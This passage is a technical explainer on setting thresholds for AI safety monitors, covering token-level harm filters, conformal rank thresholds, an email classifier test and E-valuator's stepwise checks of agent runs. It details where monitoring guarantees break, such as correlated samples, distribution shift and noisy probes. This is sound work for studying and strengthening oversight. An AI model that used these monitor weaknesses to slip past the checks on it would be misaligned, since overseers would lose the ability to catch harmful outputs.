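For example, suppose 90% of prompts always get a safe answer and the other 10% get a safe answer nine times out of ten, so π is 1%. One in 11 safe texts comes from the riskier prompts, where the odds of harm are 1/9. The average odds over all safe texts are therefore 1/11 × 1/9 = 1/99, which equals 0.01/0.99.

An operator who averaged the odds over all prompts, instead of over the prompts that produced safe texts, could get a far larger number. For example, if one prompt in a thousand had a 99.9% chance of a harmful answer, it would add about 1 to the average over all prompts, but only about 0.001 to the correct average.

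The bound now needs only the threshold and the base rate:

| Base rate of harm | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 14% | 1.8% | 16% | vacuous |

(In the prompt collections that Einbinder and colleagues used, between 14% and 21% of the calibration texts were unsafe.)

The bound is vacuous exactly when c is at least 1 − π, the overall share of safe texts. With a base rate of 1%, that means any threshold of 0.99 or higher. This is expected, because an average text has a value of 0.99 before its first token, and a filter with a higher threshold could flag every text from the start.

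The rarity of harm helps the operator here, although it made most alarms false in the earlier base-rate arithmetic. With a base rate of 0.01%, a target of 0.1% allows a threshold as high as 0.91. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the text or the shape of the score distribution.

### The same bound by counting

A shorter argument, also not in the paper, gives the same result without Ville's inequality. Suppose 10,000 of a million texts are harmful, and the filter stops each text at the first token where its value falls below c = 0.5. By the definition of the value, a text stopped there has less than a 50% chance of ending safe, so on average the filter stops fewer safe texts than harmful ones. Since only 10,000 texts are harmful, it stops fewer than 10,000 safe ones on average, which is less than about 1.0% of the 990,000 safe texts. With c at 0.1, it stops on average fewer than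 one safe text for every nine harmful ones, which is at most about 1,111 safe texts, or 0.11%.

If the filter stops only a share d of the harmful texts, there are fewer of them to set against the safe ones. The bound shrinks in proportion to this detection rate:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot d.$$

In the example, a detection rate of 60% lowers the bound at c = 0.5 from 1.0% to 0.6%.

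The argument also shows that the share of alarms that are false is less than c. We need the base rate only to convert this into a bound on the share of safe texts that get flagged.

A monitor that uses the exact value has a detection rate of 1. Once the last token of a harmful text is in place, its value is 0, which is below any threshold, so the monitor catches the text then if it hasn't already. This holds even at a threshold of 0.001, where the bound on false alarms is close to zero. No real monitor comes near this performance, because it would need to judge finished texts perfectly. The factor d matters for monitors that use a rougher probability, such as one computed from a few features of the text. The counting argument also covers these monitors, provided that the share of safe texts among those they flag is below c.

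The bound is still somewhat loose when the value jumps well past the threshold. Ramdas and colleagues say this overshoot is the main reason Ville's inequality is loose for sequences that move in steps, though they consider the effect small in practice. It may be larger in text, since a single word can turn a warning into instructions. If c is 0.5 but the value averages 0.2 among stopped texts, the filter stops one safe text for every four harmful ones. If the base rate is 1% and the filter catches every harmful text, the false-alarm rate is then 0.25%, a quarter of the bound.

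The bound is also an average over prompts. In the case where 10% of prompts carry a one-in-ten risk of harm, the bound at c = 0.5 is 1.0% overall but 11% for the riskier prompts alone.

Finally, the operator has to know the base rate or an upper limit on it. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.01% of texts are harmful, they would need about 30,000 randomly chosen, labelled texts, none of them harmful. With that many labelled texts, they could measure the false-alarm rate directly by counting how many safe ones the monitor flags.

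### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

Developers often check that a score is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of outputs with a score of 0.3 turn out safe. Even with a calibrated score, flagging outputs whose probability of being safe is under 1% does not guarantee a false-alarm rate under 1%.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, gives a counterexample. The score is the probability that an agent's run will succeed, so a false alarm is a flag on a successful run. In the example, 99% of runs score 0.005 and 1% score 0.5, and both scores are calibrated. The operator flags every run that scores 0.01 or less.

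Out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 score 0.005, and 495 of these succeed. The other 1,000 score 0.5, and 500 of these succeed. The monitor flags every run that scores 0.005, including 495 of the 995 successful runs, so its false-alarm rate is about 50% instead of 1%. The threshold does control the share of alarms that are false, which is only 0.5%. The two rates differ so much because only about 1% of runs succeed.

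The base-rate bound is vacuous here. Failed runs take the place of harmful texts, so the base rate is 99.005%, and the formula gives 100.5% for c = 0.01. The bound is vacuous whenever c is at least the share of successful runs, 0.995%, and the operator's threshold is just above that. Lowering c to just over 0.005 would leave the set of flagged runs unchanged and reduce the bound to 50%, almost equal to the true rate.

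A further problem is that checking the score repeatedly can push the false-alarm rate above the bound, even when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of texts are harmful and a monitor takes a fresh, noisy reading at each of 500 tokens. A harmful text gives a low reading 20% of the time and a safe text 0.2% of the time, independently at each token. At any one token, just under half of the texts with a low reading are safe, so the calibrated score for that reading is slightly under 0.5. With c at 0.5, the base-rate formula gives a bound of 1.0%, but a safe text has a 63% chance of getting at least one low reading over the 500 tokens.

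The formula fails here because the readings are not a martingale. A true value would take the whole text so far into account, so one low reading after 300 normal ones would hardly move it. This monitor starts afresh at every token. Even a score that is calibrated at each step can be badly wrong when it first crosses the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues make the same point about their sequential setting, and they found that recalibrating real scores did not keep the false-alarm rate below its target.

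### Replacing the exact value with a learned one

Nobody can compute the exact value, because that would require averaging over every way the text might continue. Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small neural network that takes the language model's internal state after each token as input. They trained the probe on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled replies each. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

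The probe separates safe from unsafe texts well, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96 in every quarter of the text. Its probabilities are less accurate, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency) of 0.13 to 0.20 across the datasets and quarters.

The probe's training may explain part of this gap. Unsafe texts were rare, so the training loss gave them a weight of 0.7, against 0.3 for safe ones. On its own, this weighting would turn a true value of 0.7 into an estimate of 0.5, so an operator who set c to 0.5 would actually be using a threshold of 0.7. With a base rate of 14%, the formula would then give a bound of 16% on the false-alarm rate, when the correct bound is 38%.

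Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge that a learned value may not be a martingale, in which case the theorem may not hold, so they choose c differently. They let the model write texts without the filter, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimated value in each. The filter would have disturbed a text exactly when this lowest value is below c. They then take the highest c that keeps the share of disturbed texts slightly under the target, using a small correction from conformal risk control. With 860 safe texts and a target of 5%, at most 42 may have a lowest value below c.

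The bound holds for any estimate, however poor. A bad probe gives safe texts low values, which pushes the threshold down and lets more harmful text through, but it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate above the target. The calibration texts and later safe texts must be exchangeable, and the guarantee holds only on average, so a single operator with 860 calibration texts and a 5% target could easily end up with a true rate anywhere between about 3.5% and 6.5%.

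This second guarantee rests entirely on a sample of safe texts and does not use the base rate or Ville's inequality. The theorem needed no sample, but it assumed a value that nobody has. Although the theorem still helps explain what the threshold means, the false-alarm rates certified in the experiments come from the calibration.

### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-4-E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets that contain many requests for harmful help. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 examples and calibrated on the safe texts among them, which numbered between about 790 and 860.

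The judge that labelled the training texts also labelled the results. The researchers checked 280 examples and agreed with its labels 91.4% of the time. The guarantee covers texts that this judge labels safe, and its labels will sometimes differ from a person's.

They set targets from 5% to 85% and report that the actual false-alarm rate stayed close to the target throughout. Their figures for changed texts support this. At a target of 85%, the filter changed 87.2% of the HH-RLHF texts. About 16% of the unfiltered texts were unsafe, so even if the filter changed all of those, it must also have changed about 85% of the safe ones.

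The following table gives their results for two datasets. Without the filter, 84% of the HH-RLHF texts and 86% of the BeaverTails texts were safe.

| Target rate | HH-RLHF: changed | Safe | Helpful | BeaverTails: changed | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 14.8% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 36.4% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 30.8% | 85.5% | 55.5% |
| 45% | 55.8% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 51.8% | 90.0% | 56.0% |
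| 65% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 69.0% | 92.5% | 51.0% |
| 85% | 87.2% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 47.0% |

The standard errors are up to 2.7 percentage points for safety and about 3.5 for helpfulness, so small differences between rows may be chance.

At the 5% target, the filter did not measurably improve safety on either dataset, although it seems to have found most of the harm. On HH-RLHF it changed 16.8% of all texts. If it changed 5% of the safe texts, those make up 4.2 percentage points, and the other 12.6 points are unsafe texts, roughly four-fifths of all the unsafe ones. The share of safe texts stayed about the same, so most of the changed texts were probably still unsafe afterwards. A replacement token only needs an estimated value of at least c, and c is low when the false-alarm target is strict. A monitor that blocked these texts instead of rewriting them would have stopped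 most of the harm at the same false-alarm rate.

The filter needed a target false-alarm rate of 45% to cut the unsafe share on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5%. That rate would be unacceptable for a monitor that blocks replies, but it is easier to tolerate here because a false alarm replaces some words and the user still gets an answer. Helpfulness fell by 8 to 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest targets. Part of that drop is intended, because the judge's instructions count a refusal as unhelpful even when the user asks for help with a crime.

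A false alarm can still make a safe reply unsafe. Einbinder and colleagues print six pairs of replies, with and without the filter, and in three of them only the filtered reply was unsafe. In one pair, a user asked how to make Molotov cocktails. The unfiltered model declined, but after the filter replaced a token, the reply went on to describe a Molotov cocktail.

They also compared the filter with three older methods that use the same value estimates to favour safer tokens throughout the text. Those methods changed every text, safe or not, while the filter left 83% of the HH-RLHF texts unchanged at the 5% target and 44% at the 45% target. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter balanced safety and helpfulness no better than the older methods, but its texts stayed much closer to the originals.

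In a last test, they added random noise to the value estimates. The filter produced a larger share of safe texts than controlled decoding, one of the older methods, in 14 of 15 comparisons. On HH-RLHF, safety was 93.5% without noise and 94.5% with the most noise. The test measured safety but not false alarms, and noise can raise both. Noise lowers the lowest value in a text, so if the threshold is unchanged, the filter intervenes more often on both safe and unsafe texts. An operator whose probe becomes noisier after calibration could therefore see stable safety figures while the false-alarm rate rises above its target.

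## Thresholds set from ranked benign scores

Einbinder and colleagues chose their threshold by counting how many safe texts scored beyond it. This is an instance of split conformal prediction, which uses only the order of the benign scores and ignores their mean and variance and the base rate of harm. "Split" means that the calibration outputs are separate from the data used to train the scorer. A scorer may give unusually low scores to benign outputs it was trained on, and a threshold based on those scores would be too low for new outputs.

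### The rule and its proof

For a target false-alarm rate α, the operator does the following:

1. Score n benign outputs.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. Flag every new output that scores above the threshold. (An output that scores exactly the threshold passes.)

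With 999 benign outputs and a target of 1%, the rank is 990, so nine of the calibration scores can lie above the threshold.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the guarantee in several ways, and the simplest idea is to count positions. Add one new benign score to the n old ones and sort all n + 1. If the scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions. It lies above the threshold only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k. The false-alarm rate is therefore

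$$P(\text{new benign score} > \text{threshold}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

because k is at least (n+1)(1−α). In the example, this is 10/1,000, or exactly 1%.

The "+1" accounts for the new score. An operator with 1,000 benign scores who wants a 1% false-alarm rate might choose a threshold that ten of them exceed. A new benign score could take any of 1,001 positions in the ranking, and 11 of these are above the threshold, so the rate is about 1.1%. That error is small, but with 100 scores and one above the threshold, the rate is almost 2%.

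The same rule can give each new output a p-value. The operator counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new score, adds one and divides by n + 1. The monitor flags the output if the p-value is at most α. An operator who wants several thresholds can compare the same p-value with each of them.

### Ties and small samples

Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate. If we break them at random, the combined list has a strict order, and a new score above the threshold still ranks among the top n + 1 − k. The bound therefore holds, but it can be loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average rate is below α by at most 1/(n+1) plus the probability that the new score equals one of the old ones.

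That probability can be large. In the earlier example, where 97% of benign replies scored 0.05 and 3% scored 0.9, about 30 of 999 calibration replies would score 0.9. The 990th score is then almost certainly 0.9, and the monitor flags only replies that score higher, which no benign reply does. A monitor that also flagged replies at the threshold would have a false-alarm rate of 3%. No fixed threshold can give a rate between 0% and 3%, because it must flag either all the replies that score 0.9 or none of them.

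The rank can also exceed n. With 98 benign outputs and a target of 1%, the formula gives rank 99, but there are only 98 scores. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never fires and the guarantee holds trivially. A finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 99 for a target of 1%.

### How far one calibration set can miss

The proof treats the calibration set as random, so its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, we can also work out how the true false-alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another.

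Replace each score with the share of benign outputs that score no higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. The true false-alarm rate is one minus the share at the threshold, and the threshold is the k-th lowest of n uniform numbers. Its distribution is a standard result:

$$\text{true false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k).$$

For 999 outputs and a target of 1%, this is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The next table shows the effect of sample size at the same target.

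| Benign outputs | Standard deviation of the true rate | Range that contains it 95% of the time | Chance that it exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.0 points | 0.03% to 3.7% | 37% |
| 999 | 0.3 points | 0.48% to 1.7% | 46% |
| 9,999 | 0.1 points | 0.81% to 1.2% | 49% |

More calibration data reduces how far the false-alarm rate exceeds the target when it does, but doesn't make exceeding the target less likely. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the average guarantee controls only the mean of the rate's distribution across calibration sets, and that the tail of this distribution gives the frequency of calibration sets that produce too high a rate.

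The Beta distribution requires a stronger assumption than the average guarantee does. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume independent draws for it, because exchangeability alone doesn't ensure that the distribution of calibration scores approaches the true distribution. When scores are tied, the true false-alarm rate tends to be lower than the Beta distribution would give.

### A stricter rank for a high-probability guarantee

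An operator who wants 95% confidence in one threshold has to choose a higher rank. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of benign outputs exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above α only if the threshold lies below q, and this requires at least k of the n calibration scores to lie below q. Each of them does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of a bad threshold is a binomial tail:

$$P(\text{true rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

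The operator takes the smallest k that brings this sum down to δ or less. If scores tie, the sum is still an upper limit. For 999 outputs, a target of 1% and a δ of 5%, the rank rises from 990 to 995. Only four calibration scores can then lie above the threshold, and the true rate averages 0.5%. With 9,999 outputs, 83 can lie above it and the true rate averages 0.84%, so a larger calibration set brings the average closer to the target.

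The stricter rank also satisfies the average guarantee at the same target, which not every high-probability method does.

This rule is older than AI output monitors. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used it in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* for Neyman-Pearson classification, which tries to miss as few positive cases as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate under a ceiling. Their method works with any classifier that gives scores, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) still use it in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*. The earlier *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) derives the same kind of guarantee for conformal prediction and connects it to the "tolerance regions" that the statistician Samuel Wilks introduced in 1941. Hulsman (2022) reviews this connection in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample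 Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*.

Tong and colleagues also simulated what happens without the stricter rank. They drew 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 negative cases, and for each took the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better. With the binomial rule, at least 95% of the thresholds kept the true rate at or below 5%.

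### The fewest benign outputs that work

The strictest possible rank is n, which makes the highest calibration score the threshold. All n scores lie below q with probability (1−α)^n, so the binomial rule has a solution only if this is at most δ. That gives the minimum sample size:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Target rate | Average guarantee | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
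| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These figures count only outputs with a benign label. That suits a monitor, since most of its traffic is benign. Tong and colleagues had a harder case when they applied their method to forecasts of mass killings, where the error they wanted to limit was missing one. Only 60 of 6,365 observations were followed by a mass killing, and half of those went into training the classifier. The remaining 30 were fewer than the 45 that a 5% limit needs at 90% confidence. (Their paper gives 29 for this case and 45 for a 10% limit at 95% confidence, but the formula gives the reverse.)

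An operator should collect more than the minimum number of benign outputs. At the minimum for 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate averages only about a third of the target, and the threshold depends on a single output. If raters mislabel one harmful reply as benign and it gets the highest score, that score becomes the threshold. With ten times as many outputs, the same mistake would usually move the threshold by only one rank.

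### Why ranks beat moments, and where they stop

In the example from the section on moments, Cantelli's inequality gave a threshold of 0.52 for a 1% target. If the scores follow that example's beta distribution, ranking 999 of them gives a threshold between about 0.21 and 0.33 in 95% of cases. Even the stricter rank for 95% confidence usually gives a threshold near 0.33.

When there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to fall in any position in the ranking, whatever the distribution, so the rank rule's average false-alarm rate is within 1/(n+1) of the target. The rule doesn't have to allow for a worst-case distribution, as a moment bound does.

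Taking logarithms of the scores, or transforming them in any other way that keeps their order, changes the threshold but not which outputs the rank rule flags. The classifier that gave every harmless reply 0.01 and every harmful reply 0.9 was useless under Markov's inequality at a 0.1% target. Under the rank rule, its threshold is 0.01, and it catches every harmful reply without a false alarm. The rank rule also needs less data, since 299 ranked replies can certify a 1% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality needed about 15,000 just to estimate a mean to within 0.01 at the same confidence.

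But ranks give no information about what lies beyond the highest score. Suppose the highest of 999 benign scores is 0.6, and the operator raises the threshold to 0.9 in the hope of certifying a rate well below 0.1%. Raising it can't increase false alarms, but the data don't show that it reduces them. If one benign reply in a thousand scores 0.95, a sample of 999 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the threshold of 0.9 would still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To certify a lower rate, the operator needs more benign outputs or an assumption about the shape of the tail, which would make the bound no longer distribution-free.

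### ConformalGuard: a test on email

Bista and colleagues tested the rank rule on a corpus of 39,935 public emails. Their system, ConformalGuard, scores emails rather than AI output, but two of its three scorers are general-purpose language models that an output monitor could also use. The third is BERT, a small language model they trained on part of the corpus.

They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. For a 1% target, the rule allows 19 calibration scores above the threshold, which certifies an average rate of 20/2,001, or just under 1%. The table below shows the share of legitimate emails each scorer flagged and the share of phishing and spam it caught.

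| Target rate | BERT: flagged | Caught | Claude Sonnet 4: flagged | Caught | GPT-4o: flagged | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 72.9% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 87.5% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 99.9% | 0.8% | 87.5% | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 100% | 6.0% | 97.0% | 6.7% | 95.3% |

The realised false-alarm rates stayed at or below the target except for BERT's 5.2% at a target of 5%, which chance easily explains. BERT gave 1,176 distinct scores, so its threshold could follow the target closely. The two general-purpose models gave coarse scores, so several targets led to the same threshold. At a 0.1% target, Claude Sonnet 4 caught almost nothing. BERT had an advantage, though, because it was trained on emails from the same sources, and a simple classifier could identify an email's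 source from its text 97.7% of the time.

Bista and colleagues also tried two standard ways of adjusting scores to make them better probabilities, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, with thresholds tuned on validation data. For the two general-purpose models, neither method changed any of the rates at the 1% target. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can't separate emails that have the same score.

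Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's detection rate at the 1% target from 56.4% to 80.0%, with 1.1% of legitimate emails flagged on average. But 17.2% of its decisions on test emails then depended on the random draw.

ConformalGuard uses the p-values as a false-positive budget for actions of increasing severity:

- Above 10%, the email passes without human attention.
- Between 1% and 10%, it goes to an analyst.
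- Between 0.5% and 1%, it goes to a specialist.
- At 0.5% or below, the system blocks it automatically, in a way that staff can reverse.

Therefore, on average, at most 10% of legitimate emails get anything other than a pass, and at most 0.5% get blocked. One calibration set supports all of these limits.

To find out how much calibration data they needed, Bista and colleagues repeated the BERT test at a 1% target with smaller samples drawn from the 2,000 emails. The false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% at every sample size. Its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000, and they recommend using at least 1,000. They report a standard deviation of zero with all 2,000 emails, but only because every sample of that size is the same set. A fresh set of 2,000 would give a different threshold, and under the Beta distribution the true rate would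 have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

The guarantee also requires new emails to resemble those used to set the threshold. At a 1% target, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection when its threshold came from legitimate emails in the Enron collection, compared with 1.1% when the threshold also came from SpamAssassin.

### Rank thresholds for industrial detectors

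Control engineers have also moved from moment-based to rank-based thresholds. Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, set the threshold of a plant's anomaly detector from ranked outputs recorded during normal operation. They wanted the true false-alarm rate to be within one percentage point of the target with 95% probability. A 5% target therefore allows a true rate of up to 6%, which a 5% ceiling would not, but the lower limit also rules out needlessly high thresholds.

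They compared three ways to calculate the number of samples needed. For a 5% target, an inequality that covers the whole distribution at once requires 18,460 samples. A version of Chebyshev's inequality for single-peaked distributions, applied to the true rate, requires 4,239. Using the Beta distribution directly requires 2,180, so even here the moment-based method needs almost twice as much data as the exact distribution.

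In simulations with 2,180 independent samples, 4.2% of 1,000 thresholds missed the band when the detector's outputs followed a chi-squared distribution, and 2.4% missed it when they followed a Lévy distribution. Both rates are below the permitted 5%. The Lévy distribution has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, so none of the moment bounds could have given a threshold for it.

The result was much worse when the samples were not independent. Umsonst and colleagues simulated a detector that keeps a running total of recent discrepancies, so each output is close to the one before. They calibrated on 2,180 consecutive outputs, and 34.1% of the thresholds missed the band. Consecutive outputs carry much of the same information, so the effective sample size was far smaller than 2,180.

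They then took measurements from a real device with two heaters and drew the calibration outputs at random from about 13,600 seconds of operation. At a 5% target, 4.64% of thresholds missed the band. They explain that randomly chosen outputs are rarely neighbours and so are less correlated. But they tested each threshold on the rest of the same recording, and a random split makes the two parts exchangeable no matter how strong the correlation is. The test therefore doesn't show that the threshold would hold on another day.

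An operator of an AI monitor faces the same problem if the calibration replies come from a few long conversations. A thousand replies from 20 users can be much less informative about the next user than a thousand replies from a thousand users. Drawing replies at random from those 20 users' conversations would not fix this.

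## Agent trajectories checked at every step: E-valuator

The rank rule needs one score per output. An agent's run, or trajectory, produces many scores, because a monitor has to check the run after every action to stop a bad one early. E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, is a method for setting a threshold for these repeated checks.

E-valuator starts from a verifier, a model that reads the run so far and estimates how likely the run is to succeed. A run is unsuccessful if its final answer is wrong, so an unsuccessful run may be harmless.

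### Why repeated checks add up

As with the noisy text monitor, the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. If each step has an independent 1% chance of flagging a successful run, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 steps is about 39%. In practice a verifier's scores at neighbouring steps are usually related, which tends to lower this figure. If every step gave the same score, the chance would stay at 1%.

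The operator could divide the target by the number of steps and allow a false-alarm rate of 0.02% at each of the 50. This keeps the total at or below 1% however the scores are related, but the operator must fix the maximum number of steps in advance. The operator also needs at least 4,999 successful calibration runs to set a finite threshold at each step, even for a guarantee that holds only on average. If the scores are strongly correlated across steps, the real rate will be far below 1%, and the monitor will miss failures it could have caught.

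### Calibrating on the highest score in each run

The text filter set its threshold using the lowest value in each safe text. An operator can similarly record the highest suspicion score in each successful calibration run and apply the rank rule to these maxima, since the highest score determines whether the monitor ever flags the run. Each run contributes one number, regardless of its length or how its scores depend on each other, so 99 successful runs are enough for an average guarantee at a 1% target.

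The guarantee allows for runs of different lengths, but it can fail if the typical length changes after calibration. If steps were independent and a threshold gave a 1% false-alarm rate on 10-step runs, it would give about 5% on 50-step runs. An operator whose agent starts taking longer tasks needs new calibration runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues apply the stricter, binomial version of the rank rule to the maxima to get a high-probability guarantee. The guarantee requires successful runs to be independent, but it holds for any way of scoring a step, so they can look for a score that reveals failures sooner than the verifier's own score does.

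### Measuring the evidence against success

E-valuator's score is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose mean over successful runs is at most 1. At most 1% of successful runs can therefore reach 100, so a score that high is strong evidence of failure.

One way to build an e-value is to compare how likely the verifier's scores are in failing runs and in successful ones. If S₁, …, S_t are the scores up to step t, the density ratio is

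$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

The ratio has a mean of 1 over successful runs. To compute this mean, we multiply the ratio for each possible sequence of scores by that sequence's probability in successful runs, then add up the results. The multiplication cancels the denominator and leaves the failing-run probabilities, which add up to 1. The same cancellation works for each new step given the steps before it, so the ratio is a martingale in successful runs. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α.

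For example, suppose the verifier gives a low reading at 40% of the steps in failing runs and 10% of the steps in successful ones, independently at each step. A low reading multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a normal reading multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In a successful run, the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.

For a 5% target, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. The readings low, normal, low give a ratio of about 10.7, and another low reading raises it to 42.7. A monitor that flagged a run at its first low reading would flag 65% of successful 10-step runs. The ratio rule's actual false-alarm rate is somewhat below 5%, because the ratio is always above 20, never exactly 20, when the alarm is raised.

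If the operator knows both densities exactly, the threshold 1/α needs no calibration data. The steps may depend on each other in any way, since the ratio compares the densities of whole sequences.

Unlike a calibrated probability, the ratio also corrects for the base rate. In the earlier counterexample, flagging every run with a calibrated score of 0.005 gave a false-alarm rate of about 50%. The density ratio for that score is only 2, because the score is common in successful runs too. A 1% target sets the threshold at 100, so the monitor would flag none of those runs.

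Sadhuka and colleagues also prove that this ratio is "log-optimal", meaning that in failing runs its logarithm grows on average at least as fast as that of any other e-process. An e-process is a sequence of e-values that never exceeds a martingale of the sort Ville's inequality covers. Log-optimality favours early detection, but only when the densities are exact.

### Estimating the ratio

In practice nobody knows the two densities. E-valuator estimates the ratio with a classifier for each step, using Bayes' rule. Let g_t be the probability of success given the scores so far, and let π be the share of all runs that fail. Then

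$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

This has the same form as the odds of harm in the proof for text filtering, divided by their starting level. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled runs at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, estimate π and train one classifier for each step t, which takes all the scores up to t and predicts success.
3. On the second half, compute the estimated ratio at every step of each successful run and record its maximum.
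4. Apply the binomial rank rule to these maxima.

The classifier is a plain logistic regression trained only on runs that reach step t. So if failing runs tend to last longer, a run's ratio rises simply because the run is still going.

Estimation errors can void the guarantee of the threshold 1/α, as with the learned values in text filtering. The ranked threshold's guarantee still holds with a poor classifier, which only lowers the detection rate.

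Sadhuka and colleagues want the average false-alarm rate to be at most α, so they run the rank rule with a target of 0.9α and a δ of 0.1α, which sum to α. This is more cautious than necessary, because the binomial rank already keeps the average rate at or below its own target, without adding δ. It also takes more data. For a 1% target, the second half must contain at least 765 successful runs, compared with 99 for the ordinary rank rule. For a 0.1% target, it must contain about 10,230.

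### The experiments

The six datasets cover mathematics (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and question answering (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Each dataset had one agent and one verifier. Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and their verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote down a probability of success after each tool call. The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, and its verifier was a model trained to judge reasoning steps.

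The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs, averaged over steps, ranging from 0.59 on MMLU-Pro to 0.70 on MedQA. Sadhuka and colleagues split the runs at random 50 times, each time using 20% for calibration and the rest for testing.

The E-valuator paper compares its method with several alternatives. The raw verifier flags a run as soon as the run's estimated chance of success drops below α. The ranked raw scores method applies the binomial rank rule to the verifier's scores without computing a ratio. Randomised Ville uses the estimated ratio but takes its threshold from theory instead of ranks.

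Ramdas and Manole derived the randomised version of Ville's inequality to make the original less conservative. A successful run often ends with its ratio between 0 and 1/α, and the ordinary rule does not use this final value. Under the randomised rule, the monitor still raises an alarm as soon as the ratio reaches 1/α. If the run ends first, the monitor draws one uniform number U between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the final ratio is at least U/α. For example, at a 40% target, 1/α is 2.5, so a run that ends with a ratio of 1.5 has a 60% chance of an alarm. With an exact ratio, the total false-alarm rate stays at or below α.

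The extra alarms come only at the end of a run, so they can keep a wrong answer from being returned, but they can't save computation or undo actions the agent has already taken.

On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several articles, the results at a 40% target were:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Compared with the 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% | 20 points over |
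| Randomised Ville | 41% | 84% | 1 point over |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% | 9 points of slack |
| Ranked raw scores | 12% | 36% | 28 points of slack |

The raw verifier, which has no guarantee, exceeded the target by half. Randomised Ville exceeded it only slightly. On the other datasets, randomised Ville stayed within its targets on MedQA and GSM8k but exceeded them on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute these violations to errors in the estimated ratios.

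E-valuator's false-alarm rate is probably nine points below its target because its settings are cautious. At a 40% target, it runs the rank rule at 36% with 96% confidence. If the second half of the calibration data contained about 280 successful runs, these settings would give an average false-alarm rate of 31%. With the ordinary rank rule, the average would have been close to 40%, and the detection rate might have approached the 84% achieved by randomised Ville, which uses the same kind of ratio.

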